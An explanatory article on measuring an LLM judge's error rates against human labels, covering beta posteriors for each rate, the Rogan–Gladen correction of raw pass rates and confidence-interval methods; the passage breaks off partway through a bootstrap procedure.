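# Estimating an LLM judge's accuracy from human labels, and how the number of labels in each class sets the uncertainty

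## What is measured when a judge is checked against human labels

An LLM judge is a large language model that marks another AI system's outputs as acceptable or not, usually using written criteria. The outputs may be document summaries, replies to customers or comments on students' code. Developers use judges because human review is slow and expensive. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the labour of annotating five models' feedback on 366 student programs at about 200 hours. A judge can mark thousands of outputs cheaply, but it makes mistakes, so the share of outputs it accepts can differ a good deal from the share that people would accept. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that evaluators commonly report the judge's share without a correction or a confidence interval.

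To check a judge, people label a sample of outputs pass or fail, and the judge gives its own verdict on the same outputs. Comparing the two gives the judge's error rates. This sample is the calibration set. A second, much larger judged-only set has a verdict for every output but no human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement and treats the human label as the truth, assuming that annotators either agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance. Real labels are messier, but the definitions below need that assumption. The goal is to estimate the true pass rate, θ, which is the share of the system's outputs that people would pass if they could read them all.

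### The two-by-two table

Suppose a team draws 100 outputs at random from its system, and people label 90 as passes and 10 as fails. The judge, which does not see the labels, accepts 81 of the 90 passes and rejects 8 of the 10 fails. It then accepts 80% of another 10,000 outputs.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Judge rejects | 9 | 8 | 17 |
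| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two rates describe the judge, one for each human label. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of human-labelled passes that the judge accepts, here 81/90 = 0.90. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of human-labelled fails that it rejects, here 8/10 = 0.80. In medicine, these are called sensitivity and specificity. Pass is the positive class here, but work on safety violations often treats the violation as positive, which swaps the names of the two rates.

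Each rate uses only its own column, so the team could add another fifty fails to the calibration set without changing what either rate measures. For the same reason, the TNR is calculated from only ten outputs, since the calibration set holds n1 = 90 passes and n0 = 10 fails. One different verdict among those ten would have changed the TNR by ten percentage points.

Youden's J is TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.70 in the example. It equals the rate at which the judge accepts passes (90%) minus the rate at which it accepts fails (20%). A judge that accepts both equally often has a J of 0, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is negative, the judge accepts fails more often than passes, and reversing its verdicts would make J positive. Fiedler traces the index to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1884 and William Youden in 1950.

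Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that a judge multiplies every true difference in pass rate by J. If ten in every hundred outputs turn from fails into passes, the true pass rate rises by ten points. The example judge would have accepted two of those ten outputs before and accepts nine now, so its score rises by seven points.

The judge's score on the judged-only set is the raw pass rate, p, which is 0.80 in the example. It counts some bad outputs that the judge passed and misses some good outputs that the judge failed, so it equals the true pass rate, θ, only if those errors happen to cancel. The human labels give an estimate of about 90% for θ, with a margin of six points either way because only 100 outputs were labeled. The judge's 10,000 verdicts have far less sampling noise, but they estimate p rather than θ. A formula that uses both of the judge's error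 rates can convert p into an estimate of θ.

### Why overall agreement misleads

The most familiar measure of a judge is the share of outputs on which it agrees with people. In the table, the judge agrees on 81 + 8 = 89 of the 100 outputs. A judge that accepted every output would agree on 90, because people accepted 90 of them.

The worthless judge, which accepts everything, has higher agreement because agreement is a weighted average of the two rates, θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × TNR, and the weights depend on the pass rate θ of the system under test. With 90% passes, the TPR gets nine times the weight of the TNR. The worthless judge misses the eight fails that the example judge caught but accepts the nine passes that the example judge wrongly rejected, so it matches one more human label. J is 0.70 for the example judge and 0 for the worthless judge.

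This problem arose in weather forecasting in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army forecast whether tornadoes would form in regions east of the Rocky Mountains. *Rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) reprints his results: 28 tornadoes correctly forecast, 23 missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but his critic G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still informative, because he caught 28 of 51 tornadoes and raised a false alarm on fewer than 3% of the other occasions. Ebert and Milne argue for scoring such forecasts with Peirce's measure, an older name for J, which is 0.52 for Finley.

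LLM judges tend to accept invalid outputs, an error that agreement hides when most outputs are valid. Jain and colleagues had 14 models check feedback on students' Python programs, and compared the verdicts with expert labels for six of the systems that had written the feedback. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, and most rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would still agree with the experts about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Those rates imply lower agreement than that judge's, roughly 82%, but a higher J, 0.37 against 0.21. The study covers one task and models from 2025 and earlier, so the exact rates will not carry over to current judges, but the same calculations apply to them.

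A team that picks its judge by agreement can therefore pick the wrong one. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on a proprietary set of 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violated a policy. Treating a violation as a fail, the first judge had a TNR of 0.76 and a TPR of 0.85, and the second had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge had higher agreement (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which then had to rank five systems. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, so it orders judges the same way as J. Choosing by it picked the judge that ranked the systems best 75% of the time, against 67.5% for agreement. The simulated judges' rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many of the judges were no better than chance, and the size of the advantage is weak evidence about a choice among reasonably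 good judges.

The problem persists with more recent models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 mark GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. Its verdicts matched the answer key 84% of the time, but marking every answer correct would have matched it 80.5% of the time, because GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions. They calculated that estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with this judge would take four times as many human labels as estimating it without a judge.

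The gap is widest in a study from November 2026. BLiMP is a benchmark of English grammar made of sentence pairs, with one sentence meant to be acceptable and the other not. Native speakers sometimes don't share the intended contrast, so benchmark builders pay people to find such pairs. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked whether LLMs could find them instead. They used 348 pairs, each already judged by about 20 crowd workers. In 19 of the pairs, at most half of the workers chose the sentence that the benchmark marks as acceptable. The validator's task was to flag these 19 pairs, the fails.

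Three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) chose the more natural sentence in each pair. They agreed with the majority of workers on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%), but identified only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected. A single human judge agreed with the majority less often (86.9%) but identified 47% of the rejected pairs. Since 329 of the 348 labels had majority support, a validator that accepted every label without reading the pair would have agreed with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs, in the middle of the models' range.

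Prompting the models to rate each sentence separately raised the share of rejected pairs they caught to between 0.38 and 0.52, but they also flagged many sound pairs, and agreement fell to between 0.81 and 0.90. A benchmark builder who chose the prompt with the highest agreement would therefore have chosen the one that missed the most rejected pairs.

The English result is best read as a clear case of high agreement alongside a low TNR, but the TNR is known only roughly because it comes from only 19 rejected pairs. Tang and Qu's preregistered test compared the best validator with a panel of three people on F1, which combines the share of rejected pairs caught with the share of flags that were right. The validator scored lower, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. On a Quebec French benchmark with 112 rejected pairs, the models did better, catching 0.38 to 0.46 of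 them when choosing between sentences, against 0.50 for one person. Tang and Qu caution that a label people reject is not always a mistake, because speakers also disagree about dialect and borderline grammar.

Some evaluators now report figures that help readers interpret a judge's agreement with human labels. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) lists each judge's agreement with the score of a constant judge, which gives every output the same label, and the number of minority-class cases recovered. On one set of 54 outputs, the best judge found 6 of the 7 non-compliant ones, while a judge whose own outputs were among those it graded found 3. Counts this small are weak evidence, but reporting them lets readers see how small they are.

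### Which figures move with the pass rate

Precision, the share of accepted outputs that people pass, is another common summary. In the example it is 81/83, or 97.6%. It indicates how far to trust an output the judge has accepted, but it depends on the system's true pass rate as well as on the judge. The table below keeps the judge's TPR at 0.90 and its TNR at 0.80 and changes only the system's true pass rate. It includes Cohen's kappa, a popular measure that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance.

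| True pass rate | Agreement | Precision | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 85% | 82% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 80.5% | 19% | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Precision falls because there are more fails for the judge to wrongly accept. Out of 1,000 outputs at a 50% pass rate, the judge accepts 450 passes and 100 fails, so its precision is 82%. At a 5% pass rate it accepts 45 passes and 190 fails, and its precision is 19%. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, works through a test with the same two rates and gets the same two precision figures. Precision measured on one system is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless the two have similar pass rates.

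TPR and TNR avoid this dependence because each is a share within one class. But they can still change from one system to the next if the mix of easy and hard outputs to judge is different. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) simulates a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and a test that measures the scale with some error. With 20% of people ill in both cases, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when many people were close to the cut-off, and 98% and 99% when the ill and the healthy were further apart.

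The same can happen with a judge. A garbled answer is easier to reject than a fluent one that is slightly wrong. If a new version of a system stops producing garbled answers, the remaining fails are the subtle ones, and the judge's TNR will probably drop even though the judge is unchanged. So the two rates may or may not change when the pass rate does.

### A screening test with known error rates

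Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades. They estimate how common a condition is from a test that sometimes errs, using separate evidence on how often it errs. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem for software that scores translations, chatbot replies and other generated text. They treat a metric as a test that labels each text adequate or inadequate, and estimate its TPR and TNR by comparing its labels with human ratings. They warn that this comparison needs a large sample of each class, because having too few texts in either class leaves the rate for that class uncertain.

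An HIV survey shows how much that can matter. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 225 pregnant participants in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 people with HIV and correctly gave a negative result for 31 of 32 people without it. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people.

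## A beta posterior for each of the judge's two rates

The example judge rejected 8 of the 10 fails in its calibration set, so its observed TNR is 0.80. Its long-run TNR, the share it would reject over an endless supply of similar fails, could be quite different. A judge with a long-run TNR of 0.60 would reject exactly 8 of 10 fails in about 12% of samples, and one with a long-run TNR of 0.90 would do so in about 19%. A beta posterior converts the count into a probability distribution over the long-run rate.

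### From counts to a distribution

If the judge has a long-run TNR of t and its verdicts on different fails are independent, the number of fails it rejects follows a binomial distribution. The probability that it rejects 8 of 10 fails is 45 × t⁸ × (1 − t)², where 45 is the number of ways to choose 8 fails from 10.

That formula gives the probability of the count for a known rate, whereas the team knows the count and wants the rate. The team can use Bayes' rule to infer the rate from the count, but this requires a prior, which is a distribution for t before anyone looks at the labels. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Multiplying it by the binomial probability gives a curve proportional to t⁸ × (1 − t)², because neither the 45 nor the prior depends on t. The curve is about seven times as high at t = 0.8 as at t = 0.5. Dividing it by the area beneath it makes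 the total probability 1.

The result is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹, so the posterior for the TNR is Beta(9, 3). The uniform prior is itself Beta(1, 1), and the labels simply add to its two parameters. Piech, in *The Random Variable for Probabilities*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, derives the same rule for a coin of unknown bias. For any judge:

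- TPR ~ Beta(accepted passes + 1, rejected passes + 1)
- TNR ~ Beta(rejected fails + 1, accepted fails + 1)

Von Däniken and colleagues use these two posteriors for automated metrics and take the mode, the highest point of the curve, as their estimate. The mode of Beta(a, b) is (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), which equals the observed share under a uniform prior. The mean, a/(a + b), is a little closer to 0.5. The variance, ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)], is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels.

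| | TPR (81 of 90 passes accepted) | TNR (8 of 10 fails rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(82, 10) | Beta(9, 3) |
| Mode | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 95% interval | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.94 |

Each interval leaves 2.5% of the probability below it and 2.5% above. In Python's SciPy library, `beta(9, 3).interval(0.95)` computes the limits for the TNR. Given the model and the prior, the TNR has a 95% probability of lying between 0.48 and 0.94, and about a 3% probability of being below 0.5.

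### Why the two posteriors are separate

Given the numbers of passes and fails, the probability of the two-by-two table is the product of two binomial probabilities, one for the passes and one for the fails. The TPR appears only in the first and the TNR only in the second. If the priors are also independent, the posteriors are independent, and the 90 passes do not narrow the interval for the TNR.

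*Never Mind the Metrics* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) mentions a case where independence may fail. In cell pathology, the "normal" cells in a test set may come from the same patients as the abnormal ones. A calibration set could have the same flaw if its passes and fails were replies from the same few conversations.

Grouping also affects the uncertainty within a class. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks whose questions came in groups of similar difficulty. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. Beta(9, 3) therefore understates the uncertainty when the ten fails behind it come from only two conversations.

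The posterior describes the judge's long-run rate, and the rate observed in another small sample will vary more. If the team labelled ten more fails, the chance that the judge would reject five or fewer is about 14% under the posterior, but only 3% if the TNR is treated as exactly 0.80. Lovell and colleagues plot both kinds of prediction for the two-by-two tables of classifiers, programs that sort items into classes as a judge does. The predictions that allow for uncertainty in the rates are visibly wider.

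### How the interval narrows with more labels

The table shows the posterior interval when the judge is right on 90% of the labels in one class.

| Labels in the class | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.04 |

Once there are a few dozen labels, halving the width takes about four times as many. For samples larger than 20, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, derive a width of at most about 2/√n, where n is the number of labels in the class. A width of w therefore needs up to about 4/w² labels, or 400 for a width of 0.10. This assumes the worst case, a rate near 0.5, where the binomial distribution is most spread out. For a judge that is right about 90% of the time, roughly 140 labels are enough for the same width.

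### When the judge makes no errors

A small sample often contains no errors. If the judge had rejected all 10 fails, its observed TNR would be 1 and the posterior would be Beta(11, 1). The mode is 1, but the mean is 11/12, or about 0.92.

If all n verdicts are correct, the density is proportional to tⁿ, so the probability that the rate is below x is x^(n+1). Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is 0.76 after 10 correct verdicts out of 10, 0.91 after 30 out of 30, and 0.97 after 100 out of 100. The corresponding upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(n+1), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

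The formula also gives the number of labels needed to reach a chosen lower bound. To have 95% probability that the TNR is above 0.90, a team needs 28 correct rejections and no errors. For 0.95 it needs 58, and for 0.99 it needs 298. With 30 negative labels, a single error lowers the bound from 0.91 to 0.86.

### The choice of prior

The main alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which adds half a label to each count and puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. With 81 of 90 passes accepted, the posterior mean of the TPR is 0.896 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.891 under the uniform prior, which is too small a difference to matter. With 8 of 10 fails rejected, the Jeffreys interval for the TNR is 0.50 to 0.96, and both ends are about two points higher than under the uniform prior.

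The intervals from the two priors differ most when the judge makes no errors. With 10 of 10 correct, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.78 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.72 with the uniform prior. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) consider the Jeffreys limit too optimistic in this case and replace it with a lower one, which is 0.69 for 10 of 10.

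Tötsch and Hoffmann prefer the uniform prior because the Jeffreys prior implies implausible U-shaped priors for some measures that combine the rates. They also reject the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), which adds nothing to the counts. Under the Haldane prior, the posterior is not a valid probability distribution if any cell of the two-by-two table is empty.

An informative prior brings in outside evidence. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), which models automated judges' errors, gives human annotators a Beta(1, 0.5) prior on both rates. This prior favours rates near 1 because the annotators are trusted. There is less reason to assume high rates for an LLM judge, because judges often accept invalid outputs.

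A judge's own record is a better source for its prior. Suppose an earlier version of the example judge rejected 40 of 50 fails, which gives a Beta(41, 11) prior. Adding the current version's 8 rejections in 10 fails gives Beta(49, 13), with an interval of 0.68 to 0.88. That is less than half as wide as the interval from a uniform prior, but it relies on the TNR being the same in both versions. If the new version had rejected only 4 of 10, the posterior mean would still be 0.73, compared with 0.42 under a uniform prior, so the old labels would hide a serious drop in the TNR.

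A beta prior reflects both the rate that past evidence suggests and a separate choice about how much weight to give that evidence. In Piech's example, doctors believe a medicine works 80% of the time, and it then works for 14 of 20 patients. The doctors' belief could count as 4 successes in 5 imaginary trials, 8 in 10, or 80 in 100, giving posterior modes of 0.72, 0.73 and 0.78 respectively.

A uniform prior usually makes the interval somewhat wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated systems whose true accuracies clustered around 83%, 50% or 17% instead of spreading evenly from 0% to 100%. The intervals were too wide in small samples, but the excess disappeared fairly quickly as the samples grew. A uniform prior is therefore a sensible default for a judge, and an informative prior is worth using only when the judge, its prompt and the kind of output have all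 stayed nearly the same.

### Comparison with other intervals

Evaluators who report uncertainty usually give a confidence interval, which is defined differently from a posterior. A method for 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The method's coverage is the share of its intervals that actually contain the true rate.

The textbook version is the Wald interval, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate. It treats the observed rate as normally distributed and estimates the spread from r. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but calculates the spread for each candidate rate and keeps the candidates consistent with r. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees coverage of at least 95%.

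| Method | 8 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.55 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Posterior, Jeffreys prior | 0.50 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.00 |

The Wald interval fails in both columns. It includes impossible values above 1 after 8 of 10 correct, and it has zero width after 10 of 10, even though ten labels can't prove the judge perfect. The choice of method matters much less for the TPR, with 81 of 90 correct, where all five methods have lower limits between 0.82 and 0.84 and upper limits between 0.95 and 0.96.

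More labels do not make the Wald interval reliably accurate. Brown and colleagues calculated its coverage exactly and found that it changes erratically with the true rate and the sample size. With 100 observations, a nominal 95% interval has 95.2% coverage if the true rate is 0.106 and 91.1% if it is 0.107. With a true rate of 0.2, coverage is better at 30 observations (94.6%) than at 98 (92.8%). They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

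They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage can be far above 95%. Its limits are also quantiles of beta distributions. For k correct out of n, the lower limit comes from Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper from Beta(k + 1, n − k), while the uniform-prior posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Each limit omits one of the two labels that the uniform prior adds, which makes the interval wider. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that practitioners still use exact intervals widely because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

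Bowyer and colleagues repeated the comparison for LLM evaluations, many of which now have only tens or hundreds of questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and uniform-prior posteriors came close to 95% at every size.

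The main simulation favours the posterior because it drew the true accuracies from the same prior that the posterior assumes. The pattern was much the same when the accuracy was fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, which is a more relevant check for a single judge. So either the Wilson interval or the posterior will do for one rate. The posterior is more convenient when a calculation combines both rates, because software can draw random values from each rate's posterior and put them through the formula.

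### Published classifiers reanalysed

Tötsch and Hoffmann computed separate posteriors for the TPR and TNR of 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine. The test sets had between 8 and 350 samples, and only one classifier came with confidence intervals. The posteriors' 95% intervals were often more than 20 percentage points wide, and a few were wider than 60. The classifiers were found by searching Google Images for two-by-two tables with fewer than 500 test samples, so the collection is weak evidence of how common this problem is.

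One classifier estimated whether cocaine samples were of high purity, which prosecutors in some countries may treat as evidence of trafficking. It correctly identified all 26 high-purity samples and 6 of the 8 low-purity ones. With high purity as the positive class, the TPR was 100% (interval 89% to almost 100%) and the TNR was 75% (interval 43% to 95%). These are the shortest intervals that hold 95% of the probability, so they differ slightly from equal-tailed intervals. The posterior for the TNR, Beta(7, 3), gives a 9% probability that the test would label more than half of low-purity samples as high-purity. Tötsch and Hoffmann argue that a courtroom judge who heard the range would be more hesitant to rely on the test than one who heard only "75%".

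Lovell and colleagues used the same data to show what goes wrong without a prior. If we assume the TPR is exactly the observed 26 out of 26, the model predicts that the classifier will never miss a high-purity sample. With a uniform prior, they found TPRs from 0.8 to 1.0 plausible on further samples.

Adding test samples from only one class does not narrow the interval for the other class's rate. Another of the 24 classifiers had 203 test samples, 188 positive and 15 negative. It was right on all the positives and on 13 of the negatives. The equal-tailed interval is about 2 points wide for its TPR and about 34 points wide for its TNR, from 0.62 to 0.96.

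Tötsch and Hoffmann also calculated the posterior of TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J. The method is to draw a TPR and a TNR at random from their posteriors, add them, subtract 1, and repeat thousands of times. For the example judge, J has a mean of 0.64 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.84. The TNR accounts for about 93% of the variance in J, because it is estimated from only 10 labels, while the TPR is estimated from 90.

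The example judge is almost certainly better than chance, but four of the 24 published classifiers had a considerable probability of a negative J, which would make them worse than guessing. Three of those four appeared in papers that also presented an alternative the researchers preferred. The fourth had correctly classified 28 of 37 positives and 3 of 7 negatives, for an observed J of 0.19. In the published version of *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021) put the probability that this classifier's J is negative at about 14% and recommend testing it again on a larger set. The seven negatives contribute about 84% of the variance in J.

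## From the judge's raw score to the system's true pass rate

The example judge accepts 80% of the judged-only outputs. Its TPR and TNR determine how common each kind of error is at any given true pass rate, so the team can use them to estimate the true pass rate from the 80%.

### The correction

The judge accepts an output in one of two cases. Either the output is a pass and the judge recognises it, which has probability θ × TPR, or the output is a fail and the judge misses it, which has probability (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR). The raw pass rate is the sum:

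p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Since TPR − (1 − TNR) = J, this simplifies to p = (1 − TNR) + θ × J. As θ goes from 0 to 1, the raw pass rate rises in a straight line from 1 − TNR to TPR. Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / J

For the example judge, the estimated true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.857. As a check, 1,000 outputs at that rate would include about 857 passes and 143 fails. The judge would accept about 771 of the passes and 29 of the fails, for a total of 800, which matches its raw score of 0.80.

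Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper calls the share of positive tests a "bad estimate" of how common a disease is. Von Däniken and colleagues derive the same formula using Bayesian inference. If the two rates are known exactly and every value of θ is equally likely beforehand, the corrected estimate is the peak of the posterior for θ.

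### When the raw score is too high or too low

The error in the raw score is the share of outputs that are wrongly accepted minus the share that are wrongly rejected:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − TNR) − θ(1 − TPR)

The judge's raw score is too high for a weak system, because the judge wrongly passes some of its many bad outputs, and too low for a strong system, because the judge wrongly fails some of its many good ones. The two errors cancel when the true pass rate is θ = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR). Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, so its errors cancel at θ = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

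| True pass rate | Raw pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

For the example judge, with its higher TNR of 0.80, the errors cancel at 0.67. A raw score of 0.80 is therefore too low.

Lee and colleagues show that errors in the estimated TPR and TNR leave a small bias in the corrected estimate. For a judge whose TPR and TNR are both q, with m calibration labels split evenly between the classes, that bias is roughly 2q / [m(2q − 1)²] times the bias of the raw score. With q = 0.7 and m = 200, the corrected estimate's bias is about 4% of the raw score's.

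The added variance matters more. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner, who found that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw score. This can happen when the true pass rate is near the point where the judge's errors cancel, because the raw score has little bias there to remove.

### When J is close to zero

The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any error in p by 1/J. An error of one percentage point in p shifts the corrected estimate by 1.4 points if J is 0.70 and by 10 points if J is 0.10. Errors in the TPR and TNR grow in the same way. If J is 0, p is the same for every value of θ, so it contains no information about the true pass rate.

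Fiedler found a case close to this limit. Two judges marked answers that Gemma 3 12B, a small language model, gave to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25), and Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.34). The intervals for Gemma 3's corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval and, when J is low, making a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better-looking answer.

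A clearly negative J is less of a problem. The formula gives the same estimate whether or not the team reverses the judge's verdicts, because reversing them changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

### Estimates below 0 or above 1

If the example judge's rates were exactly 0.90 and 0.80, its long-run raw pass rate would lie between 0.20 and 0.90. If it accepted 93% of the judged-only outputs, the corrected estimate would be 0.73 / 0.70 = 1.04, which is impossible for a pass rate.

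Chance is one explanation. With 81 of 90 passes accepted, the posterior probability that the TPR is above 0.93 is about 10%. The other explanation is that the rates do not apply to these outputs. Edwards and colleagues list this among the causes of impossible estimates in epidemiology, where researchers often take a test's error rates from a different group of people.

Lee and colleagues' code replaces an estimate above 1 with 1 and an estimate below 0 with 0. This gives a usable number but hides how far the estimate fell outside the range, so the team should look at the original estimate first. An estimate slightly outside the range is unsurprising with a small calibration set, but one far outside it, after hundreds of labels in each class, suggests that the judge's rates have changed.

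### A posterior for the true pass rate

If the TPR and TNR were known exactly, the only uncertainty in the example would come from the sample of 10,000 verdicts, and the 95% interval for θ would be 0.85 to 0.87. That interval is far too narrow, because the TNR comes from only ten fails. Three common methods account for the uncertainty in the two rates.

Von Däniken and colleagues compute a full posterior for θ:

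1. Choose a candidate value of θ, a TPR and a TNR, and calculate the raw pass rate they imply.
2. Calculate the binomial probability of the observed count, 8,000 acceptances in 10,000, at that raw pass rate.
3. Average this probability over all values of TPR and TNR, weighted by their beta posteriors, Beta(82, 10) and Beta(9, 3).
4. Multiply by the prior for θ, repeat for every candidate θ, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

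The average in step 3 is a double integral with no known closed form. Von Däniken and colleagues approximate it on a grid of 2,000 values of θ and 1,000 values of each rate. For the example judge and a uniform prior on θ, the 95% interval is about 0.70 to 0.96.

Random draws are easier to program:

1. Draw a TPR from Beta(82, 10), a TNR from Beta(9, 3) and a raw pass rate from Beta(8001, 2001).
2. Put the three values into the correction formula.
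3. Repeat at least 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

This gives about 0.73 to 0.97. An Ausvet online calculator for disease surveys also uses beta distributions for a test's sensitivity and specificity, and simulates prevalence with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The draws do not reproduce the integral exactly, because they start from a uniform prior on p rather than on θ. About 0.8% of the draws in the example are above 1, whereas the integral covers only values between 0 and 1. Discarding the draws outside that range and weighting the rest by 1/|J| gives the same posterior as the integral. This gives more weight to draws with a low J, which is why the integral's interval extends further down. With more labels, the two results become almost identical.

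### An adjusted confidence interval

The second approach needs no simulation. It uses Rogan and Gladen's variance formula, which accounts for the error rates being estimated, and the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this interval is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. In Edwards and colleagues' HIV survey, where the estimate was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, the interval would run from −4.9% to 9.7%.

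Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed an adjusted version in 2014, which Lee and colleagues apply to LLM judges. For a 95% interval:

1. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of the calibration set. The example's TPR becomes 82/92 = 0.891 and its TNR becomes 9/12 = 0.75, which are also the means of the two beta posteriors. Add 1.92 acceptances and 1.92 rejections to the judged-only set.
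2. Apply the correction formula to the adjusted rates, which gives 0.857.
3. Calculate the standard error, √[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n0 + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n1] / J, using the adjusted rates and counts. Here it is 0.052.
4. Shift the centre by 7.68 × [θ × TPR(1 − TPR)/n1 − (1 − θ) × TNR(1 − TNR)/n0], which is −0.010 here. The 7.68 is 2 × 1.96².
5. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

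The result is 0.75 to 0.95. Lee and colleagues publish the calculation as a short Python function.

### Resampling the calibration set

The third approach is the bootstrap, which treats the calibration set as a stand-in for the population it came from. ai-evals-course's *judgy*, a Python package that corrects judges' scores, uses a bootstrap with 20,000 resamples by default. It assumes that TPR + TNR is above 1. The blog post *Why LLMs Can Actually Judge Other LLMs (And It's Not Cheating)* describes the steps:

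1. Draw 100 outputs at random from the 100 in the calibration set, allowing repeats, and keep the human label and verdict for each.
2. Recalculate the TPR and TNR from this new sample.
3. Put them into the correction formula with the original raw pass rate, 0.80.
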